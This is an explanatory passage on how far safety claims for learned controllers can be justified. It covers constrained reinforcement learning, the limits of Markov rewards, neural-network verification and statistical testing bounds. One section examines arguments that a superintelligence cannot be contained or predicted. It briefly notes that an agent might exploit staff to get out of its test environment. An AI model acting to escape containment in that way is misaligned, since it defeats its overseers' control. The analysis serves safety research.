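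The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that an ordinary reward problem always has a best policy that does not randomise, whereas a constrained one may need a policy that does. In the post's two-action simulation, the policy and the penalty weight adjusted to each other, and the policy settled on the right answer only when it changed more slowly than the weight. When the weight changed more slowly, the policy kept swinging between its extremes. According to the post, nearly all constrained-learning papers that use two speeds make the weight the slower of the two. The policy may then appear to meet the constraint on average over many rounds of training, but an engineer who stops the training and installs the latest version could get either extreme.

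Designers may prefer a controller that does not randomise, since it is hard to justify an accident by saying that the machine chose its action at random. However, the post proves that deciding whether any non-random policy satisfies a set of constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all large problems efficiently.

The Lagrange method can also exceed the limit by a wide margin while it is still adjusting the price. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) was an early and influential attempt to keep each intermediate policy near the limit as well. The algorithm collects runs with the current policy and uses them to estimate the reward and cost of slightly different policies without running those. For a candidate policy π and the current policy π_k, the estimate of the reward is

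L(π) = J(π_k) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[A(s, a)]

where J(π_k) is the current policy's return and A, the advantage, is how much better an action is than the current policy's usual behaviour in that state. The average runs over states that the current policy visits and actions that the candidate would choose. A second estimate of the same form covers the cost. Both are accurate for small changes and become less so as the candidate begins to visit different states, so the algorithm searches only within a "trust region", a limit on how far the new action probabilities may differ from the old. Within it, the algorithm picks the candidate with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost meets the limit.

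*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the 2017 method as bounding the worst-case constraint violation at each update. This bound limits how far the average cost could exceed d after an update, but it does not limit the harm in the worst run. The 2017 paper reports that the update with the full guarantee would take steps too small to be useful, particularly when γ is close to 1, so the algorithm people run is an approximation.

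### What a met average allows

If training works and the controller averages 0.01 violations per run, a fleet of 100 robots each making 50 deliveries a day would have about 50 violations a day. Over twenty days, that amounts to 1,000 violations in 100,000 runs, with the fleet remaining within its constraint throughout.

Even so, the constraint can bound the probability of a violation. If every violation costs at least 1, the proportion of runs with any violation cannot exceed the average cost per run. An average of at most 0.01 therefore means that at least 99 per cent of runs are free of violations. This is a probability bound of the middle strength, and it covers a whole run instead of a single moment. It depends on counting violations equally regardless of when they occur, but many algorithms discount later costs as they do later rewards, so a violation near the end of a long run may add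 almost nothing to the total.

Setting the limit d to zero would turn the constraint on average cost into a hard constraint. Costs cannot be negative, so they average zero only if violations have probability zero. Massiani and colleagues treat their problem as this special case, which is why a large enough penalty can succeed there but not when the limit is above zero. However, a robot among unpredictable people may be unable to achieve an expected cost of exactly zero.

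### Requirements that no single reward can express

Ordinary reward training turns everything the designer wants into one number per step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks can be expressed by Markov rewards, which depend on the current state and what happens next but not on the earlier history. In one version of the question, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies score equally well and every other policy scores lower. They proved that for some tasks no such reward exists.

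One of their examples can be adapted to the warehouse. A robot passes charger A and charger B on every round and should charge at exactly one of them. The controller's only input is which charger it is at. Let A₁ and A₀ be the rewards for charging and not charging at A, and B₁ and B₀ the same for B. The two acceptable policies score A₁ + B₀ and A₀ + B₁. For both to be optimal, each must equal the maximum score, M, so together they add up to 2M. The two unacceptable policies, charging at both and charging at neither, score A₁ + B₁ and A₀ + B₀. These scores contain the same four rewards, so they also add up to 2M, and since neither can exceed M, both must equal M. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too.

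An engineer could fix this by adding "has already charged on this round" to what the controller receives. The example therefore partly shows that the state should include whatever the rule depends on, which is harder when a rule concerns permissions, promises or earlier warnings. Abel and colleagues also found the problem outside contrived cases. They drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every condition they tried, some of the sets were inexpressible.

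Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They tested it on a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35 per cent chance of slipping sideways. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious beside the fire, and training with the constructed reward found one of them. The usual reward for this grid, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led to slightly different behaviour. But the algorithm needs a complete description of the environment, and they proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. A reward that expresses a safety rule correctly in the simulator might not do so in the building.

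Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a stricter standard by requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. They proved that when a designer has several objectives, a single reward can produce the desired ranking only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. The goal "deliver as many bins as possible while keeping safety above a threshold" is not a weighted sum, so no single reward expresses it except in trivial cases.

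The staff-only shortcut shows why the order matters. With a penalty of 0.4, going round scores 0.6 and the shortcut 0.5, so going round is best, as intended. But suppose a slower, entirely safe route scores 0.3, below the shortcut. If training never discovers the faster safe route, it will favour the shortcut. A larger penalty would rank the slow route above the shortcut, but a policy that takes the shortcut rarely enough would still outrank the slow route.

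The difficulty largely disappears under the weaker standard, which considers only the best policy. Skalse and Abate note that for any fixed policy that does not randomise, some reward makes that policy optimal. This is consistent with the threshold results, in which a large enough penalty makes a safe policy optimal. The appropriate standard depends on how close to optimal the trained policy gets.

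Skalse and Abate prove two further limits that matter for safety, one of which concerns caution about risk. Reward training favours an even chance of 11 points or nothing, worth 5.5 on average, over a certain 5. A designer might try to correct this with a new reward under which each extra point of a run's old total adds less to its new total. For discount factors of 0.5 or more, which covers nearly all practical use, no reward can do this across all possible runs. The only changes available are rescaling the total and adding a constant, and training would still favour the gamble after either.

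The other limit concerns rules about what a controller could do. "You should always be able to return to the start" requires a robot to keep an option open, whether or not it ever uses it, while a reward depends on what actually happens. Skalse and Abate proved that no single reward expresses such a rule in every environment, unless the rule is trivial. A suitable reward does exist for any one known environment, but building it requires listing every state from which return is possible. The safe set is defined in the same way, as the states from which the system could still avoid harm. An engineer who wants to reward a controller for staying in the safe set has to work out that set first, and could also use it to build a safety filter.

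None of this rules out other forms of training, and Skalse and Abate list specialised algorithms for each of their three kinds of task. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify exactly when a single reward can capture a goal. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) showed that a broad class of goals, including constrained problems, cannot be written as a reward that stays the same over time. The Lagrange method partly avoids this obstacle because its combined reward changes whenever λ does. The practical risk is that a designer writes a constraint as a fixed penalty and assumes the two are equivalent.

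### From the optimum to the trained controller

Most of these guarantees apply to optimal policies. A real controller is trained on finite experience, its neural network only approximates the best behaviour, and the algorithm may stop at a policy that no small change improves even though a very different one would be better. When *Shortcuts and Boundaries* added a penalty for violations, safe completion of 32 unfamiliar tasks rose from 53.1 to 89.1 per cent, but about one attempt in nine was still unsafe or unfinished.

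Rare violations are a particular problem because the algorithm learns from a penalty only when the controller incurs it. If a certain behaviour causes a collision once in 100,000 runs, there is about a 90 per cent chance that 10,000 training runs will contain no such collision. Under the threshold calculation, the penalty must be larger when violations are rarer, but if no collision occurs in training, the training data are the same whether the penalty is 100 points or 100 million.

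Engineers can provoke more violations in a simulator, to the extent that it reproduces them faithfully, but they can hardly do so on a real machine. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) point out in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* that most safe reinforcement learning methods still visit unsafe states while they learn, including those that use penalties or set limits on averages or probabilities. Even methods that train a separate network to predict danger need examples of danger.

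### Learning without leaving a known safe region

Lim and colleagues tried to remove unsafe trials altogether. Their method starts from a behaviour policy that is supposed to stay in the safe set. This policy can come from a hand-written controller or recorded safe runs. It does not have to be good at the task, but its actions must vary enough for the algorithm to learn from them. The algorithm then estimates the value of each action in each state from this safe experience.

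This creates an unusual difficulty. The data contain no accidents, so nothing in them marks a dangerous action as bad, and the algorithm may overestimate actions it has never observed. Lim and colleagues therefore penalise departures from the behaviour policy. Where there is a fixed list of actions to choose from, the best policy under this rule is

π(a | s) ∝ π_b(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

where π_b is the behaviour policy, Q the estimated value of the action, and λ now sets how strongly the method holds the controller to the behaviour policy. If that policy chooses one action half the time and another once in a thousand, the second needs an enormous advantage in estimated value before the new controller chooses it often.

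The method's safety depends on the assumption that the behaviour policy never leaves the safe set. Lim and colleagues call this assumption "primarily conceptual" and say that in practice they allow a small probability of unsafe states. The formula also uses a slightly smoothed version of π_b that gives every action some probability, so a controller that samples its actions could occasionally take an unsafe one. They tested the method on two standard toy problems: crossing a small frozen lake with holes and balancing a pole on a moving cart. It generally learned to outperform the behaviour policy it started from. With continuous actions and a behaviour policy estimated from recordings, however, it became overcautious and performed poorly.

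Su and colleagues avoid new trials by training a controller on a fixed set of recorded runs. They discard every run whose total cost exceeds the limit, then relabel the rest so that each appears to start with the full budget. If the limit is 10 and a run cost 4, they add 6 to the remaining cost shown at every step. The controller can then learn by imitating all the runs within the limit, instead of only the few that came close to it. It met the limit in 35 of 38 test tasks. The limit applies to average cost, so some of the runs it learned from could contain violations. Training the controller causes no harm, but making the recordings may have.

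Both methods need someone to supply knowledge of what is safe, either as a trustworthy controller or as records with correct labels. A safety filter that blocks dangerous actions during training needs this knowledge too.

### Which strength of claim each method reaches

The table's second column gives the strongest claim the theory supports when all its conditions hold. The third gives what a developer can claim from training alone, before anyone has tested the finished controller.

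| Method | If the theory's conditions hold | From training alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Hard constraint, if the system is deterministic, safe behaviour is possible and the penalty is above the threshold | Weakest level: training discourages violations |
| Lagrange multiplier | Average cost at most d, and so a probability bound per run if every violation counts fully | Weakest level: the installed version may be above or below d |
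| Constrained Policy Optimization | Average cost within a proven margin of d after each update | Weakest level: the practical algorithm approximates the proven one |
| Learning inside a known safe region (Lim and colleagues) | No unsafe trials, if the behaviour policy never leaves the safe set | Weakest level: the learned controller stays close to the behaviour policy but can depart from it |
| Learning from recorded runs (Su and colleagues) | Average cost at most d | Weakest level: three of 38 tasks exceeded the limit |

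A developer can raise the claim to the middle level by freezing the controller and measuring how often it fails, because the probability bound then comes from tests of that version. The highest level still needs the prior knowledge of the machine and its surroundings that Krasowski and colleagues describe, which someone has to establish separately from the training.

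## Whether some unpredictability must remain

Some researchers have argued that engineers could never work out in advance everything a frozen controller will do, even though it computes its commands from a fixed list of numbers. They argue that computation itself has limits, that people cannot predict a system more capable than they are, or that training leaves much of a controller's behaviour undetermined. If any of these arguments held in full, nobody could justify a hard constraint on a learned controller. However, programs called verifiers already prove such constraints for small networks, although each proof rests on assumptions about the world outside the network.

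### The undecidability argument

In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no procedure can take any program and any input and always determine correctly whether the program will eventually stop. Computer scientists call this question the halting problem, and they call a question undecidable when no procedure answers every instance of it correctly. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a paper that a journal published in 2021, used this result to argue that nobody can build a perfect detector of harmful programs. Their proof has four steps:

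1. Suppose a detector exists that takes any program and any input, and always determines correctly whether running the program will harm people.
2. Pick any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then does something that harms people.
3. If T stops, the new program goes on to cause harm. If T never stops, it never gets that far. The new program is therefore harmful exactly when T stops.
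4. Run the detector on the new program. Its answer reveals whether T stops, so the detector would solve the halting problem. Nothing can do that, so the detector cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, which Alfonseca and colleagues also cite, extends the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as never hitting a person. To apply this to a superintelligent machine, they assume the machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input.

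The proof is correct, but it rules out only a detector that is right about every program. People can often tell whether a particular program is harmful. For example, a program that prints one word and stops harms nobody. The proof also allows for a detector that sometimes answers "don't know". An operator such as a warehouse manager would accept running only the programs that such a detector clears, even though this would block some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this approach by defining containment so that the control strategy must allow every program unless there is reason to predict harm.

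A robot's network is also much simpler than an arbitrary program. It performs the same number of additions, multiplications and comparisons for every input, then stops. A computer can therefore determine in finite time whether any scanner reading within a certain range can produce a speed command above one metre a second. However, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that questions of this kind are NP-complete for a common type of network, so the time needed by every known method can, in the worst case, grow very rapidly with the network's size.

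Verifying a language model can be decidable but far from practical. With a limit on input length, the number of possible inputs is finite, and a computer could in principle try them all. But *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that this number grows exponentially with length, and that a verifier which only observes inputs and outputs may have to try every one. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 word pieces, which gives about 4 × 10³⁷ possible inputs of just eight pieces. Practical verification therefore has to restrict the inputs to a set with a regular structure and reason about the whole set at once.

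An agent that can write and run its own programs comes closer to what Alfonseca and colleagues assume. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they reject it for superintelligence because a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty needs open-ended programs and inputs. Their argument is partly about usefulness, since people could restrict such a machine until they could verify it, but they would lose much of what they wanted it for, far more than they would by restricting a robot that carries bins.

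### Predicting a more capable agent

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its goals. In his proof, a person who could predict every decision of a superintelligence could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

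The doubtful step is the inference that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as smart as the system. Someone who isn't clever can predict them by running a copy of the system on another computer. The inference is more plausible when the person has no copy, as in Yampolskiy's examples. One is that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which move it would make on each turn.

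They did, however, expect it to try to win, and it won. Yampolskiy cites Vingean uncertainty, named after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, which is the idea that as a program grows more capable, people become less sure of its exact actions but more sure of the outcome. This helps with safety only if the system pursues the outcome people want. People can easily predict that the warehouse robot will deliver its bins quickly, but this prediction does not cover what will happen to the person behind the blind corner.

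A safety claim needs a limit on what can happen, which can be set without forecasting each action. If the robot's motors cannot turn fast enough to exceed one metre a second, an engineer can rule out higher speeds on a level floor without knowing the route. Yampolskiy reports several arguments of this type, including that chemistry is understood well enough to conclude that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. He also reports the reply that a smarter agent may know facts that its overseers do not. On this view, people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, and it would be surprising if the present generation were the first to know all the relevant laws.

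How far to trust a limit therefore depends on how well people understand what enforces it. A motor's top speed is well understood, but a rule that staff must not let an agent out of its test environment depends on human psychology, where, as Yampolskiy notes, people keep discovering surprising ways to exploit others. He concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". Gaps in human knowledge do leave some risk, but the same is true of bridges and aircraft, and being unable to predict each action adds little risk where a well-understood limit applies.

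An agent does not have to be more intelligent than people to surprise them. Killer whales attacked SeaWorld's trainers without any warning that the trainers recognised. Yampolskiy also mentions that a less competent system may surprise people by searching among options they find hard to think about.

### Controllers with equal test scores

For most robots today, a more immediate source of uncertainty is that training and test results do not show which rule the controller has learned. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The same training process can produce many models that score equally well on tests but behave differently in use.

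A small example shows how this happens. Suppose the warehouse robot decides whether to brake by calculating

s = a·V + b·L

where V is 1 if its camera detects an orange vest and 0 otherwise, and L is 1 if its scanner detects legs and 0 otherwise. It brakes when s is at least 0.5. In the simulator everyone wears a vest, so V and L are always equal, and any a and b that add up to 1 give a perfect score. Training might return a = 1 and b = 0, a robot that brakes for vests, or a = 0 and b = 1, a robot that brakes for legs. Which one it returns may depend only on the random numbers it started from. When a visitor without a vest enters the aisle, the first robot calculates 0 and drives on, while the second calculates 1 and stops.

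Engineers could tell the two robots apart with a single run without a vest, even though a million more simulated runs with vests would not help. Unlike the limits that Turing and Church found, this uncertainty comes from missing information, and engineers can reduce it by varying the tests or removing the vest signal from the inputs. However, they have to think of the vest first, and a large network may rely on thousands of such coincidences that nobody has listed. Underspecification also means that evidence about one controller may not apply to its replacement. A controller retrained on the same data may get the same score but brake for vests, even if the original braked for legs.

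Verification can help because it covers combinations that nobody thought to test. If an engineer asks whether the robot brakes whenever L is 1, whatever the value of V, a verifier will find that the first robot fails when V = 0, even if the engineer has never considered vests.

### How a verifier works

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. A unit of the most common type, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, adds up weighted values from the previous layer, passes the total on if it is positive and outputs zero if it is not:

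ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

To verify a network, an engineer defines a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. A verifier then searches the region for a counterexample, which is an input that leads to a forbidden output. If the verifier proves that none exists, the proof covers every input in the region, usually infinitely many.

Katz and colleagues illustrate their method, Reluplex, on a network with one input x between 0 and 1. One hidden unit computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and the output y is their sum. Suppose outputs of 0.5 or more are forbidden. Reluplex starts with every value at zero and repairs one contradiction at a time. To look for a forbidden output, it sets y to 0.5. The first unit must then output 0.5, so x must be 0.5. The second unit receives −0.5 and outputs 0. All the equations now hold, so x = 0.5 is a counterexample.

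If only outputs above 1 are forbidden, the verifier can prove the property. Because x is at most 1, the first unit outputs at most 1. The second unit never receives a positive number, so it always outputs 0, and y cannot exceed 1.

Most units in a real network can be on or off, depending on the input. A network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one. Reluplex treats a unit's two cases separately only if repeated repairs fail to settle it. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the units this way was often enough for the resulting bounds to fix all the others.

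They tested the method on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Engineers compressed the table into 45 networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and uses five numbers, describing the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, to choose one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification methods included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a finite number of simulations cannot rule out bad advice between the tested points.

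Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. They proved for 42 networks that, within specified ranges, the advice is never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. A property about distant, slower aircraft took about 110 hours of computing to prove for 41 networks, and the verifier timed out on the other four. For one property, they found an input on which a network disagreed with the original table, confirming a discrepancy also seen in simulations.

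### The size of network that verifiers can handle

Many newer verifiers enclose the whole input region in a simple geometric shape and calculate, layer by layer, a shape guaranteed to contain every possible output. If this shape avoids the forbidden outputs, the property holds. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem into smaller parts and tries again. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete, meaning they should never prove something false but may fail to reach an answer.

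An annual competition tracks progress in neural network verification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams and 30 sets. The ACAS Xu networks, some of which took days to check in 2017, are now among the smaller problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or about 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Entrants propose many of the problems and vote on which ones count towards the main track, so this is not the success rate to expect for an arbitrary network.

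The problems that Ladner and colleagues list show how the size of the network trades off against the breadth of the question:

| Network | Adjustable numbers | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers for small control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | Does a safety condition hold in every state within set bounds? |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Is the advice right throughout a range of encounters? |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Does the label of one image survive a tiny change to every pixel? |
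| Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The same, for another set of images |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | Does the label of one image survive changes to between one pixel and all of them? |

Verification of the small networks covers everything that could happen within their bounds. For the large networks, most verification questions concern only images very close to a single image, and a proof for one image does not carry over to the next. The transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, are also deliberately small, with two or three layers, and label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

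Networks that are easier to verify often perform worse. One set of problems uses image classifiers that researchers had trained to make proofs possible. At the largest of three disturbance sizes, a typical network labelled 57 per cent of ordinary images correctly, and the verifier could prove the label stable for only 35 per cent. Even with 1,000 seconds per question, about 5 per cent of 60,000 questions about these classifiers remained unsettled.

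Checks on language models are at an earlier stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes checks on GPT-2, which has 124 million adjustable numbers, that cover small changes to the numerical representation of an input. Some of the certificates were wrong until the researchers increased a safety multiplier. They then found no errors in 450 cases, a third of them on GPT-2, but the main success rate fell from 54 to 40 per cent at one size of change. Because the researchers set the multiplier by trial and error, the result is closer to a well-tested estimate than to a proof.

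### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the property as written, which may be wrong. One of the ten ACAS Xu properties required that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found that 35 of the 36 networks they checked violated it. They later judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so an aircraft already turning may keep turning for a while. An incomplete specification is more dangerous, because a network can satisfy it and still cause an accident.

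The proof also covers only what the network does with the numbers it receives, so it does not protect a person whom the scanner misses. Camera images are harder than scanner readings, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a person. One problem set in the competition avoids this difficulty for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. A second network generates the image from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The verifier can then check all positions within a range, but the result applies to the real runway only as far as the generated images match what the camera would see.

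Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most work on these networks checked single pieces of advice, whereas the system exists to prevent collisions. Each piece of advice changes the aircraft's course, which changes the next input, so a series of individually reasonable turns can still end in a collision. Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's possible states to a finite grid and worked backwards from collisions to see whether any permitted starting point led to one. When they could not prove safety, they refined the grid until they found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, also allowed a collision. This does not contradict the earlier proofs, which were about advice in particular situations.

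Analysing the whole loop requires a model of how the machine moves, and that model can also be wrong. In another of the competition's problem sets, a trained neural network approximates a small drone's equations of motion, so a proof of stability applies to the approximation.

Even the arithmetic can differ between verification and use. Verifiers usually reason about exact numbers, but real computers round, and the result can depend on the order of operations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that misled every verifier they tested by detecting such details of the computer and changing their behaviour accordingly. An ordinary training run is unlikely to produce such a network by chance, so the result matters most where someone might tamper with the controller. Tools that analyse the program as it will run could close this gap, but *Floating-Point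 Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) found that networks of 64 to 512 units were at the upper limit of what such tools can handle.

Verifiers are programs, and they contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded one answer from the winning tool that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and 94 from the tool that came fourth. A false proof can also go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. The organisers want verifiers to eventually output each proof in a form that can be checked separately.

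### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that developers add three parts to their safety claims: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and the paper argues that equally dangerous AI systems should face standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would bear the burden of demonstrating that their systems are safe. The paper also argues that systems with these guarantees could stay competitive with those without them.

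Alfonseca and colleagues had already objected that verification cannot cover machines with open-ended tasks. A more practical difficulty is building the world model. Aircraft follow well-understood equations, and a few numbers describe an encounter between them. No comparable equations predict how a customer will react to a chatbot, or cover every object a household robot might hand to a one-year-old. Krasowski and colleagues recommend a model that allows for more than will really happen, which need not be exact. But a model that allows for nearly anything a person might do leaves the robot with few permitted actions, and many of the tasks people want general-purpose AI to do involve people.

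A less ambitious use of proof is to verify a small component that checks a larger system. One problem set in the 2026 competition uses networks of about 4,000 adjustable numbers that classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers reworded each sentence in many ways and turned every version into a list of 30 numbers. A verifier must then prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the smallest box containing all those lists. The researchers suggest using such classifiers to screen the inputs of larger systems. The proof does not cover the language model that turns words into numbers, or rewordings that fall outside the box.

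By 2026, controllers with very few inputs were the ones for which verification had come closest to the full proposal. In the competition, the problems that combine a controller, the equations of motion of the system it controls and a safety condition for every state within set bounds have between two and six state variables. The warehouse robot might be simple enough to verify if its controller used only a handful of distances and speeds. An engineer could then try to prove that it always brakes in time under stated assumptions about people and floors. No comparable proof is within reach for a robot that works from camera images and spoken instructions, or for a language-model agent, so a developer has to rely on statistical bounds from testing and on safeguards outside the controller.

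## What testing and driving records can establish

Developers who cannot prove a controller safe usually run it many times and count the failures. This method works for a controller of any size and requires no knowledge of its internals. It can support a claim of the middle strength, which is a bound on the probability of failure. The length of the record limits how tight that bound can be.

### The rule of three

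Suppose the warehouse robot completes n runs without touching anyone, and every run has the same probability p of a contact, whatever happened on the others. The probability of a clean record is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance, so they set the expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

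n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after 10,000 runs without a contact, an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of a contact is below 3 in 10,000 per run. If the true probability were higher, fewer than one in twenty sets of 10,000 runs would be free of contacts. The true probability may be far lower, but 10,000 runs cannot show that. Showing at the same confidence that it is below one in a million would take three million runs without a contact.

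Failures weaken the bound by raising the 3 to about 4.7 after one contact and about 6.3 after two. A controller that touched people twice in 10,000 runs has an observed rate of 1 in 5,000, but the engineer can claim only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,600.

### How far a fleet would have to drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the US research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars by treating each mile as a trial. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

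A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so it would have a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. A fleet with half the human death rate would pass about 22 per cent of the time, and one with a tenth of the human rate about 74 per cent. If one person died during the test, the distance needed would rise to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to measure a failure rate, or to show an improvement on human drivers:

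| Aim, at 95 per cent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20 per cent below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

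The figures in the middle row are large because precision depends on how many failures have occurred. Measuring a rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 failures, and at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would drive 8.8 billion miles before 96 deaths occurred. Safer cars would have to drive even further. The last row assumes that the fleet is 20 per cent better and that the test must have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. A larger improvement takes fewer miles to confirm.

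Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving before they released the cars to the public. They recommended simulation, tests of chosen scenarios, and pilot schemes under rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. Injuries are common enough that road testing can provide useful evidence about them, but developers have to accept much of the risk of deaths before they can learn how often deaths occur.

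### The older argument about critical software

Computer scientists had reached a similar conclusion in 1993 about software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Designers of civil aircraft often worked to a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that, even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

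Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so observing a single failure would take more than a million years with one test unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

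Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. For an observer who begins with no knowledge at all, the probability that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. To be 95 per cent sure of the next 1,000 hours, the observer needs 19,000 failure-free hours. A stronger prior belief gives a stronger conclusion, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief rather than on the test. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the system will probably run for a million without failure must already have believed nearly as much before the test.

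Testing a program and fixing the faults that appear would take too long to bring it up to the aircraft standard. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which removing successive bugs had cut one program's failure probability per input from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. They extended the trend and estimated that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the standard. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years, because the common faults show up early and the rare ones remain.

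Their calculation has an exception for systems that make decisions rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes about 1.3 years. A simulator gives robot developers some of the same advantage if the simulated situations resemble real ones.

If a development method has produced ten safe products out of ten, Littlewood and Strigini's formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives an 11/12 chance that the eleventh will be safe, again for an observer with no prior knowledge. They thought that combining such a record with a long failure-free test would improve confidence, but not dramatically. British nuclear guidance of the time reflected the limits of such evidence and never credited safety-critical software with better than one failure in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 trials without a failure can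 support that figure. A plant that needs a lower risk has to achieve it through separate safety mechanisms.

### What the count takes for granted

The calculations are valid only if test conditions match use. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another. Ten thousand clean runs on a quiet night shift are therefore weak evidence about the day shift. A longer night-shift record does not reduce this problem, which is another case of distribution shift.

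These bounds also assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the robot's 10,000 runs cover only 20 shelf layouts, with 500 runs in each, and whether it hits someone depends entirely on the layout. The engineer then has only 20 independent trials, and the bound is 3/20, or 15 per cent, instead of 3 in 10,000. Similarly, an engineer who pairs two controllers can multiply their failure probabilities only if their failures are independent. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Separately trained controllers may well share hard cases too.

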